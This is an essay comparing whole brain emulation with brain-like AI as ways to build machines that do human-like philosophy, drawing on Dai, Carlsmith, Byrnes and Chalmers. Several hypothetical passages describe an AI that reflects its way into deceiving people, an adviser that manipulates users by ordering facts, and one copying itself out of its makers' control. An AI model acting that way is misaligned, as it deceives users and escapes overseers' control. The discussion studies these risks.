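# Whole brain emulation or a high-level model of brain algorithms: two ways to build an AI that can do philosophy as humans do

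## What are the two proposals, and what is the philosophical work for?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular person's brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain, turn the scan into a program that thinks, learns and acts as that person would over long periods, and run it. Brain-like AI is a looser proposal, in which builders would find out which learning and motivation algorithms the human brain runs, write their own versions, and let the system learn from its own experience, without scanning anyone's brain. Nobody has built either yet.

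Some people who work on AI safety worry that machines will outdo humans at science and engineering while reasoning badly about ethics and other philosophical questions. They would rather leave those questions to a machine that thinks as humans do. A faithful emulation of a philosopher's brain would do philosophy as well as the philosopher did, but it looks very hard to build. It is less clear whether a brain-like AI could do the same job, and the answer depends on what philosophical work it is needed for.

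A connectome is a map of the brain's neurons, the cells that carry signals, and its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A brain's learned content is the memories, concepts, beliefs and habits it picks up over a lifetime. This content is separate from the algorithms that do the learning and from the innate drives, the built-in signals that make some things rewarding and others aversive. These signals include food and pain, as well as social signals such as sympathy and the wish for approval. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that the brain is like a reinforcement-learning system, one that learns to act so as to get more reward. If so, the brain needs a reward function, and the innate drives fill that role, though Byrnes admits that this simplifies a little.

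### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long raised the worry about philosophy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claims that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions, and that humans find these questions hard to answer. Without those answers, an AI might work exactly as its makers intended and still steer civilisation by a mistaken idea of what is worth having.

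The philosophical questions involved cover most of the field. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (Dai, 2013) concerns an AI powerful enough to determine what happens to the reachable universe. Such an AI would need to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, a question for moral philosophy that also depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need sound views in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it could go on making poor decisions forever. Dai's later notes, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, give a more immediate example. How people ought to treat AI systems may depend on an understanding of consciousness, which nobody has.

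In 2019 Dai thought of five ways things could go right. People could solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers. They could instead solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, until they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding in. Third, the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or use simulations of humans to work on the problems. The other two would give people more time. Humanity could agree to stop technological progress somewhere between the arrival of AI and the settlement of space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AIs could stay corrigible, meaning open to correction and direction by their users, and keep those users safe while the ones who care about philosophy work on it. Dai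 doubted that any of the five would go smoothly, given commercial competition, the difficulty of coordination and how easily people's values can be corrupted.

A commenter under the post asked whether "a pretty good future" might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that it does, but he did not want to rely on that chance where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. This position is sensible, though it weakens the argument from a proof that everything depends on philosophy to a reason to put more effort into it.

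In the same thread, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that AI might help with philosophy as much as with technology, since there is plenty of philosophical writing to train on. Dai answered that experiments and real-world results correct mistakes in technology, so developers can push machine learning hard there. Philosophy has no such check, so a system could drift into bad philosophy and its users might not notice. Much of the interest in human-like machines comes from this difference. When people cannot check the answers, they tend to trust the process that produced them, and human thought is the only process with any record in philosophy.

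### Why copy the thinker and not the writing?

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Someone considering for the first time whether insects matter morally may notice that the case is strange, feel confused and start to reason, rather than confidently apply old habits. This reasoning is slow, and whole traditions have worked on single problems for centuries without finishing.

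He compares philosophy to a general Turing machine, an idealised computer that can change its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final answer is correct, but an onlooker can never tell whether it has stopped for good. If this were the only machine anyone had for solving a set of very important problems, its owners would want to work out how it functions and make copies. If they could not, they would put layers of protection around it.

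There is a tempting shortcut, which is to train a machine-learning system on the visible output until it behaves like the original. Dai gives two reasons against it. The original may have internal state that nobody can observe. And without an understanding of the original, nobody can tell whether the imitation will settle on the same answers in the end. He makes this concrete by splitting philosophical reasoning into three activities:

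- proposing new ideas and arguments,
- evaluating the ones already on the table,
- updating some hidden state, in the light of past arguments, that changes how the thinker does the first two.

Machine learning might capture how humans evaluate philosophical ideas, but there are too few examples for it to learn how they propose them, and the hidden state does not appear in the data.

These are reasons against copying what philosophers write. They are weaker reasons against copying whatever in philosophers produces the writing, which is what both brain-based proposals do. An emulation would copy the hidden state along with everything else in the scan. A brain-like AI would have the mechanisms that build such a state, but would have to use them to build its own.

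### Black boxes, white boxes and something in between

In the 2013 essay, Dai sorted the options by how much the builders understand. Normative AI, as he called it, has the answers to philosophical problems written into it. A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve the problems, and its builders don't need to know what doing philosophy involves. A white-box metaphilosophical AI contains an explicit account of philosophy in the form of an algorithm.

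He found fault with all three. Normative AI requires its builders to foresee every philosophical problem that will come up. A black box is hard to test or debug because nobody understands what is in it. He thought the white box was perhaps the most promising, mostly because too few people had tried to build one for anyone to call it impossible, but he saw no progress on it. At the time, he preferred to make humans smarter before anyone attempted the rest.

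Whole brain emulation is the purest form of the black-box approach. One commenter under the 2013 essay proposed putting a team of emulated researchers inside an AI's goal definition, so that the AI would deal with outside dangers while the team took as long as it needed over moral philosophy. Dai objected that an AI might need superhuman power before it could run the emulations at all, which would leave no safe way to test the arrangement. The commenter replied that once people had developed emulation technology themselves, they could test the emulations in the ordinary way, since the box would contain only humans. Dai then cited someone else's argument, which he found fairly convincing, that brain-inspired AI or crude emulation would probably arrive before good emulation. In this discussion, the early arrival of brain-like AI was a problem for the plan. The proposal to use such AI for philosophy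 tries to turn that early arrival into an advantage.

In Dai's scheme, brain-like AI is a white box with respect to learning but a black box with respect to philosophy. Its builders would understand how it learns and what it finds rewarding, but they would not have written down what good philosophical reasoning is. If the system became good at philosophy, it would have developed the skill during its upbringing, as people do, and the skill would be stored in many learned parameters that nobody can read. Understanding how the system learns might help with testing its philosophy, but that understanding would not replace a solution to metaphilosophy.

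### Three designs

Both proposals assume that a computer can do what a brain does. Byrnes defends this assumption in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* with a thought experiment. He imagines removing 99.8 per cent of a person's neurons and connecting the rest by radio to an external computer. He claims that the person would be as competent as before if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program. A computer could not replace most of a spleen in this way, because a spleen's work is not information processing.

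Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, contrasts two ways to arrive at the right program by imagining the source code for each. In the first, the code is an enormous list stating, for example, that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse, and so on through the whole brain. The programmers know how each part responds to its inputs but need not know what any of it is for. In the second, the code looks like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with learning algorithms that a person can read and variables that have names like "value function" and "prediction error vector". The programmers load parameters from a scan of one human brain into these algorithms. The parameters hold that person's experience, beliefs and desires, but they remain illegible.

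The second version, the one Byrnes thinks is feasible, still uses a scan. His route to an upload starts with measuring a human connectome, as the rival route does. Researchers then work out how the brain works, return to the microscope for whatever the first scan missed, and finally create the upload. His view therefore doesn't support the claim that a scan is unnecessary when the aim is to reproduce a person. The scan-free design is his upload without the loaded parameters, so its learning algorithms start from scratch.

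| Design | What the source code contains | Scan of a person? | Source of the learned content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation without understanding | Numbered neurons, their properties and their connections | Yes | One person's life, implicit in the copied wiring |
| Reverse-engineered upload | Named learning algorithms and innate drives, plus parameters from a scan | Yes | One person's life, loaded into the algorithms |
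| Brain-like AI | Named learning algorithms and innate drives | No | The system's own upbringing |

The designs overlap in practice. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that researchers will pass through many stages of partial brain emulation before they reach a whole one. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some, but not all, of the features that make a human brain capable. Someone who stopped at a late enough stage and understood what they had built might have something close to the third design.

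### The case for doing without a scan

The five premises below are reconstructed from the writings of Dai and Byrnes, neither of whom sets out a full argument that a scan-free brain-like AI would be good enough for philosophy. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes thinks it likely that people will build AI on the brain's algorithms, but says he is undecided whether the future would go better with that kind of AI than with another.

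The closest the comment threads come to this argument is an exchange between Shah and Dai. Shah expected AI systems to end up with roughly the human mix of abilities, including philosophy, because developers would produce them through a process similar to the one that produced humans. He was thinking of the game-playing and language systems of 2019, not models of the brain. Dai agreed that this was possible. He wrote that humans developed philosophical ability for "some mysterious reason that we don't understand" and that AI might develop it for the same reason, but he thought it risky to count on this. Building a brain-like AI would be a deliberate attempt to improve those odds, since the builders could try to copy all the features of human minds that are likely to make philosophy possible, even if nobody knows which one does.

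1. *Philosophy needs human kinds of intuition and reflection, and does not need a particular person.* Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses the term "human-like philosophy" for reasoning that extends and revises concepts in ways humans would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith (2026) puts it in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. The premise is that membership of the kind is enough. Dai's black box points the same way, since it calls for one or more human philosophers and does not name them. If any of a thousand thoughtful people would do, then perhaps a thousand-and-first who never had a biological brain would do too.

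2. *These capacities come from a modest number of algorithms together with a human-typical upbringing.* Byrnes regards the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns and uses them to choose actions. He treats the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deeper, as collections of many small components that the genome specifies one by one. "Modest" therefore does not mean a handful. Byrnes puts the number of functional parts at no more than hundreds or low thousands, on the ground that some 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain's design and build the rest of the body as well. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had floated a similar idea in 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation* he called it possible, and not necessarily true, that a relatively small number of basic algorithms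 do most of the brain's important cognitive work.

3. *People can understand those algorithms sooner than they can emulate a brain.* It sounds odd that understanding should be easier than copying. Byrnes explains it with a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach movements of crustaceans. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for years and still cannot fully explain how the cells produce their behaviour. What the cluster achieves is simple, though: it makes a rhythm, and a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a line of code. A high-level model has to do the useful thing that a circuit does and may ignore how the circuit does it. Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex and much less so for the hypothalamus and brainstem, where an instinct may have no tidy purpose to find. He expects human-level AI to come before uploading.

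4. *The builders can supply the upbringing.* An emulation would arrive already educated. A brain-like AI would start closer to a newborn, and someone would have to give it what a child gets on the way to becoming an adult who can argue about ethics: a language, other people to deal with, a culture to absorb and disagree with. In Dai's three-part picture, past arguments shape the hidden state that governs which new arguments a thinker proposes and which ones persuade them. The upbringing is thus part of what makes the philosopher, and getting the algorithms right does not supply it.

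5. *Small errors in the model do not change where reflection ends.* Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the state that someone reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Any high-level model of the brain will leave things out, and some of its innate drives will be slightly too strong or too weak. The premise is that such a system would still end up within the range of views that thoughtful humans reach. Dai's doubt about machine-learning imitations, that nobody could know in advance whether they would settle on the same answers as the original, applies to an approximate model of a brain as well. To accept the fifth premise is to hold that human reflection tolerates a certain amount of error in the machinery that carries it out.

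## How human-like must a machine be to do philosophy for us?

The case for building such a machine without scanning a brain starts from the premise that philosophy needs human kinds of intuition and reflection, but not those of any particular person. Carlsmith gives the fullest argument for the first half of that premise in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He begins with how philosophers ordinarily take a concept that works well in daily life and ask how it applies to a case that rarely comes up there. For example, one philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, and another describes someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person's belief is true and well grounded, yet most people feel that it is not knowledge, so the proposal needs repair. At other times philosophers set the feeling aside, because the principle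 it conflicts with is simple and attractive enough to keep.

Machine learning has a similar problem. A system learns from a limited range of examples and must then act on inputs unlike any of them, which engineers call out-of-distribution generalisation. Carlsmith compares people's settled judgements to the training examples, and philosophy to the method people use to go beyond them. A capable AI would constantly have to go beyond them, because it would have information and abilities that no human has had, in a world that AI had already changed. Its users might be unable to tell it what "honest" or "harmless" requires in those conditions.

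Carlsmith's next step is contentious. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to a question such as whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with the same values might reach different verdicts because they refined the concepts involved differently. People still want the extension done in their own way, although they could not say exactly what that way is, and it is probably complicated and full of accidents of human psychology. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than good or correct philosophy. On this view, teaching an AI philosophy would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where one might expect any rational being to arrive at the same results.

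People differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, so it is unclear whose way "our way" refers to. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to. He assumes only that the answer is a human or a group of humans.

### Knowing how, and being inclined to

Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does that sort of philosophy when a question comes up. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, because a system that is better than humans at everything is better at this too. A superintelligence facing a moral dilemma would know how humans would resolve it, but the danger is that it would not care about resolving it that way.

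He also gives reasons why the disposition might be unusually hard to instil. Different species of intelligent alien would plausibly converge on similar ways to judge whether a new technology is safe, because some ways predict accidents better than others. Training on many subjects might therefore push an AI towards good safety reasoning by default. If human ethical reflection is one possibility among many, nothing pushes an AI towards it in the same way. Like Dai, he adds that philosophers never find out from events that they were wrong, as forecasters eventually do.

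Dai is more worried about capability. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, he warned that AIs might fail to learn some important part of human philosophy in time, while appearing competent. If they overtook humans in most fields but lagged in philosophy, he thought it would probably be too late to stop.

Carlsmith's division doesn't require the machine to have a human-like mind. An AI with no moral intuitions of its own could in principle do human-like philosophy by predicting where human reflection would lead and acting on the prediction. A brain-like AI would extend concepts as humans do because it thinks as humans do, so nobody would have to elicit the behaviour from a system that was able to behave otherwise. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Humans often know what they would endorse on reflection and do something else. Carlsmith also points out that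 an AI might begin with a commitment to honesty, reflect on it, decide that other things matter more, and start to deceive people. This could happen even if the AI reflected exactly as humans do.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that heavily overlaps with honesty but does not match it exactly, and that refines the concept by "schmilosophy", a method slightly unlike the human one. Schmonesty might, for example, forbid false statements but be less strict about leaving out facts that nobody asked about. Schmilosophy might give a little more weight to simple principles than people do. Two humans whose ideas of honesty differ slightly can both be honest in the cases that matter, and Carlsmith thinks this AI could be too, even in some unfamiliar situations. It would fall short of human standards of honesty in some cases at the edges of the concept, where the answer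 depends on fine detail and the differences in starting concept and method can add up.

### Four grades of similarity

"Human-like" covers a wide range, and an argument that works for one part of it may fail for another. At least four grades need separating:

- *The same person.* The machine reaches the conclusions that one named individual would reach, with that individual's memories, loyalties and blind spots.
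- *A typical human.* The machine's drives and judgements fall within the normal human range, as a newborn's eventually do, but it is a copy of nobody.
- *A kindred mind.* The machine shares human intuitions about cases and human habits of reflection, and differs in other ways. It might have no body, no fear of death or weaker social drives.
- *A competent outsider.* The machine reasons well and knows a great deal about human opinion, but has no human intuitions of its own.

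Whole brain emulation aims to recreate the same person. The builders of a brain-like AI would aim for a typical human but would probably get a kindred mind, since they could hardly copy every drive exactly or give the machine an ordinary childhood. The premise under test therefore amounts to the claim that a kindred mind is good enough for philosophy and a competent outsider is not.

### Pigs

Faithful emulations of a transplant surgeon and a vegetarian might disagree about whether experiments on pigs are acceptable. Dai mentions in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) that an unnamed acquaintance expects the first well-aligned AI to develop uploading quickly and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. Someone would have to choose whose brains to upload, and that choice could determine the answer to a question like the one about pigs.

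A machine modeled on a typical human, rather than a particular person, would also give a verdict within the human range, and its upbringing would strongly influence which one. Choosing the typical human over the particular person can change the verdict, but only in the way that replacing one member of an ethics committee with another can, where both members are able to do ethics.

A machine with a human-like mind can also reach a different verdict because of whom it favours. Many people who accept medical experiments on pigs do so partly because they and the patients are both human. A machine might share the human habit of favouring one's own kind but not count humans as its kind. It might then weigh pigs and patients more evenly than most people do, and forbid the experiments. If its builders gave it a strong attachment to humans and too little sympathy for animals, it might allow things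 that would horrify most people. In both cases its reasoning would look human, but an error in one drive would have changed its verdict.

A competent outsider has no inclination towards any particular answer. It could begin from the principle that equal suffering counts equally, whoever suffers, or just as easily from the principle that only beings able to make agreements have moral claims. Both are simple and consistent, but they lead to different conclusions about every painful experiment that promises only a small benefit. The outsider could instead set its own principles aside and work out what people would conclude after long thought. People could check its work, argue about it for years and change the law again if they came to regret it. On the question of the pigs, an outsider with the right disposition might therefore serve about as well as a mind like ours.

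### Persuasion

Suppose an AI adviser knows a user extremely well. It has several true and relevant facts to give her about a decision, and it can predict that she will say yes if she hears them in one order and no in another. There is no neutral order. Does the adviser manipulate her if it picks the order that leads to the answer it thinks best?

Carlsmith treats manipulation as the clearest case in which philosophical mistakes could be disastrous. He thinks it plausible that if AIs ended up systematically manipulating humans, that would be an existential catastrophe. Yet people understand the concept poorly. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but it is hard to say whether emotional rhetoric does. AIs would soon be able to predict and control people's responses far better than parents, teachers or advertisers can. They often could not ask for guidance, because the interaction might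 be too complicated to explain or the time too short. Sometimes asking would raise the same problem, since the AI has to phrase the question somehow and the phrasing affects the user's answer.

An emulated person would have learned what manipulation is among people who could not be read this well, so even a perfect copy would face unfamiliar cases. An advertiser and a therapist would probably disagree about what counts as manipulation, but both would remember being flattered, pressured or talked into things, and resenting it when they found out. A typical human raised from scratch would have such memories too, if other people had treated it in the ordinary way. People probably rely heavily on this kind of resentment to recognise forms of manipulation they have not met before.

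A machine that thinks much as humans do might still lack a human adviser's scruples about manipulating people. If the order of facts never swayed the machine, it might see nothing wrong with choosing an order that sways someone else. If it wanted approval somewhat more than humans do, it might regard steering the user towards a comfortable agreement as tact. The difference from a human adviser would be small in any one conversation, but the machine might hold millions of conversations a day.

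The competent outsider does worst on persuasion. If manipulation means causing false beliefs, no ordering of true facts counts as manipulation. If it means influencing people by anything other than reasons, every ordering counts, and so does the adviser's tone of voice. The outsider could try to predict what the user would endorse on reflection, as it could with the pigs, but her reflection also depends on how the adviser presents the matter, so there is no single answer to predict. A mind with human intuitions would face the same difficulty, but it could at least fall back on its own judgement. Persuasion therefore supports the premise much more than the pigs do, but it is also the case in which a kindred mind's small departures from the human pattern would do the most damage.

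### Are there right answers to find?

So far human verdicts have served as the standard. If philosophical questions have objective answers, likeness to humans matters only to the extent that it helps a machine find them, and it might hinder the machine instead. For example, a competent outsider with no loyalty to any species might see the truth about the moral status of pigs sooner than people do.

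Carlsmith leaves this possibility open. He also suspects that much of philosophy is clear thinking carried further than usual. Its preference for simple theories, for instance, comes from fields where the answers are more objective. To that extent, any strong reasoner would share our way of doing philosophy. He thinks contingency is most likely in ethics, but expects to find some elsewhere. For example, when science replaces the worldview in which a concept developed, there may be no fact about whether the concept still applies, only people's dispositions to keep it or drop it.

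A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that an AI would not need to learn philosophy from humans, because philosophers analyse concepts by applying them to imagined cases. For example, someone pictures a raven with grey feathers, notices that it still seems to be a raven, and concludes that blackness is not part of the concept. An AI that could do this would not need to be taught, and an AI that couldn't would not get far in philosophy anyway. This seems right about the method, but the judgment about an imagined case depends on the concept the AI applies, and a concept such as manipulation comes from human life. The AI would therefore still need human concepts, even if it didn't need human philosophy teachers.

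Dai objects for a different reason. He wants to know how philosophical reasoning should work, just as decision theory describes how people should choose rather than how they do. Humans, he wrote in the same thread, produce a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise the good. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that certainly holds a small sum. A highly reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Dai thinks the player should take only the closed box, and he estimates that about half of philosophers would take both. If he is right, a machine that reasons as philosophers do has an even chance of getting the problem wrong, and making it a more faithful copy would not improve its odds.

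The example works only if one side is making a mistake. The commenter with the grey raven suggested that the two sides are answering slightly different questions. Taking both boxes may be the most useful act in that situation, while the most useful general rule for making decisions would recommend taking one. Another commenter suspected that Dai sometimes confuses uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel the same, but they call for different machines. A machine that investigates better would help with uncertainty, but an undecided person needs to choose, or to have a machine that chooses as they would.

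Dai has another worry about disagreement, which he raised under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. People disagree so much, even within a single tradition such as analytic philosophy, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. AI builders seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, perhaps with some compromise between them. He finds none of these acceptable. Both brain-based designs have this problem, because whoever commissions an emulation chooses whom to scan, and whoever raises a brain-like AI chooses the culture it grows up in.

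Philosophers disagree even about the method of reflection. Another commenter on the essay warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, and cited moral philosophers who criticise it. Some of them want ethics to rest on foundations, and would not revise basic principles to fit opinions about cases. A machine with "human habits of reflection" would therefore have to have some humans' habits rather than others'.

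Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, offered a more modest standard in the thread under Dai's post. A good answer does not contradict itself, is parsimonious (no more complicated than necessary), and still seems "intuitive" after people have thought it over properly, which includes testing special cases and relating the answer to empirical data. Kosoy thinks people can make progress with this rough standard without solving metaphilosophy first. But intuitions vary, a commenter replied, and this is one reason philosophers fail to converge. The problem is clearer in Kosoy's sketch of a formal version, where parsimony becomes a mathematical preference for simple hypotheses and intuition becomes the opaque reasoning at the core of whichever agent is doing the thinking. A competent outsider could fully satisfy this formal standard with intuitions that no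 human shares.

Intuitions about cases may not be the only contingent part of philosophy. One commenter observed that a powerful mind could have almost any final goal, so builders who want a particular goal need some way to put it there. The same might hold for its priors, the degrees of belief it has before seeing any evidence, and for its decision theory. Two reasoners with the same evidence about pigs' brains and behaviour could then disagree about whether pigs feel pain, without either having made an error. When someone else in the thread suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, Dai called it "definitely a possibility". Another commenter concluded that people could not then leave the choice of method to AIs, and would need to settle which methods they endorse before handing the work over.

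None of these exchanges settles whether the answers are objective. The premise doesn't depend on resolving this, because it requires only that on some important questions, human reflection is either the standard itself or the best available guide to it. The premise would fail if human reflection were shown to be a bad guide to objective answers, and Dai's doubts about human philosophers suggest it may be.

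### How much precision do the important cases need?

Carlsmith argues that even if philosophy is contingent, a machine need not match human reflection almost exactly. An AI needs no subtle philosophy to see that people would object to the worst things it could do, such as killing everyone, copying itself out of its makers' control or lying about its motives. On many other questions, a well-behaved AI could ask people when it was unsure. The features that make a case hard also tend to make it matter less. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, since the features that make this doubtful also take away much of what people value in living things. And people get philosophical questions wrong every day, such as whether a remark was dishonest, usually without lasting harm.

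Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that nobody could even build an AI that reliably maximised paperclips, because its search would lead it to strange objects that it counted as paperclips and people did not. Carlsmith answers that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular AI puts on it. An AI that keeps its conduct honest puts much less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

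He therefore argues that people should first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, which need not be very human-like, and then use them to find out how to handle the questions that require a closer match. He says these AIs might help with whole brain emulation, among other things. He admits that manipulation undermines this plan, because any advanced AI that helps with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

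This helps brain-like AI less than it first appears to. Most of the leeway Carlsmith finds, including his tolerance of schmonesty in everyday work, is in tasks that nobody needs a brain-like machine to do. People who would hand philosophy to such a machine are thinking of the remaining questions, and he expects those to require a considerably more human-like AI.

### Would a reasoner without experience see the problem?

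Consciousness is one of the remaining questions, and others depend on it. Whether pigs feel anything matters to the ethics of animal experiments, and whether an upload would feel anything matters to anyone considering uploading. Humans start thinking about consciousness from their own experience of it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, retells Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour vision but not what it is like to see red. A machine with no experience at all would lack this kind of knowledge about every experience, with no prospect of gaining it. It might read what people have written about consciousness, decide that they were confused, and make policy for pigs and uploads on that basis. A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* has a similar fear. He believes that the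 usual physical picture of the mind is incomplete and that the methods of enquiry popular among AI researchers cannot reveal the gap, so builders might pass the mistake on to their machines.

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience vanished all at once, replacing one tiny part would have taken the person from full consciousness to none. If it faded, a person with hardly any experience left would still sincerely report that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that experience would most plausibly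 stay throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does. Chalmers grants that nobody understands how silicon could be conscious, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

If Chalmers's argument works, it covers a faithful emulation, but it does not extend so easily to a brain-like AI. Chalmers allows engineers to replace whole brain areas at a time, provided each replacement does exactly what the original did. An AI built without a brain scan has no original to match. It would share with humans only the organisation that its builders had understood and copied. It would be conscious if that level of organisation is the one that matters for consciousness, but nobody knows which level that is.

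Another functionalist reply does not depend on whether the machine has experience. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers asks why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so if all human behaviour has a physical and functional explanation, this remark has one too. A machine with the right mechanism would then be puzzled as people are, whether or not it felt anything. Chalmers argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would call itself conscious and find its consciousness puzzling. On that view, even a competent outsider would arrive at the problem by itself.

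Other explanations tie the puzzle to more particular features of the human mind. According to the neuroscientist Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain's model of its own attention leads it to claim awareness. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, he describes this as an engineering theory of how a biological machine comes to claim that it has a hard problem. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces the puzzle to people's inflated expectation that someone else, or they themselves, could understand them perfectly. If so, a mind that did not expect to be understood might describe the redness of an apple and find nothing left to explain. A weak social drive would then distort a machine's metaphysics as well as its social behavior.

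A builder might also copy the brain's broad workings without reproducing the puzzle of consciousness. Byrnes has proposed that what people call awareness corresponds to a serial stream of processing in the brain. In a discussion of his *Rooting out free will intuitions*, a critic replied that a system could fit this description and never claim to be conscious, or could claim it in a very different way from humans. Any high-level model could have this problem, because its builders might leave out the features that produce the puzzle.

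A machine that found nothing puzzling about consciousness would still have something in common with some humans. Chalmers notes that some people reject each of the intuitions behind the hard problem. But some of them may feel an intuition and reject it for the sake of a theory, whereas the machine would never have felt it. Chalmers hopes that researchers will build computational systems that make reports like ours about consciousness. The builders of a brain-like AI could try a version of this before asking it about pigs, by keeping all writing about consciousness out of its education and seeing whether it raised the hard problem unprompted.

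## How feasible is it to emulate a brain from a scan?

A faithful emulation of a philosopher would find consciousness exactly as puzzling as the philosopher does, and its builders would not need to know why. This is the main attraction of copying a brain instead of designing one. Whether anyone can make such a copy depends on microscopy, cell biology and computing. So far, researchers have come anywhere near it only in very small animals.

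In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set the goal of a one-to-one model containing every relevant property of the brain. Sandberg later wrote that this requires understanding the brain's parts and their interactions, but not the brain as a whole. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that the difficulty depends mostly on which properties are relevant. The task is enormous but looks feasible if only the wiring matters, and the prospects are much less clear if the chemistry in and around the cells matters too. A molecule-for-molecule copy would need far more information than anyone could collect in the next few decades.

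*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews what the field has achieved since the roadmap and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't. This difference matters for philosophy because the questions people most want to hand over to an AI are ones that no diary answers.

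### Imaging and tracing

Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive, because the later steps destroy its brain. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to map the wiring, and people check and correct the result. Modellers then build a simulation from the wiring and the recordings, run it in a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

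The table shows how far each step had got by 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half | 136 neurons, steering towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, once a second | A robot that holds its place in moving water |
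| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Roughly the upper third of the brain | 127,400 neurons, feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | One million, twice a second | 231,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (0.00007%) | About 100 | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The first complete wiring diagram, the worm's, was published in 1986 after fifteen years of work. The team had to piece it together from several animals. Later diagrams of single worms show that worms of the same age and sex share most of the places where neurons touch, but up to 40 or 50 per cent of their synaptic connections can differ. Nobody knows how much those differences matter to the worm. Human brains presumably vary a good deal more, so emulating a particular philosopher would require a scan of that philosopher's brain rather than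 an average one.

Tracing neurons has become much faster. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. A later project, FlyWire, reconstructed the whole brain of a female fly, with more than 50 million synapses, in 33 person-years. It reduced proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron.

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS consortium. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte. Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Before cutting up the tissue, the consortium recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over fourteen sessions. Researchers can therefore compare wiring and activity in the same mammal, which few other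 datasets allow.

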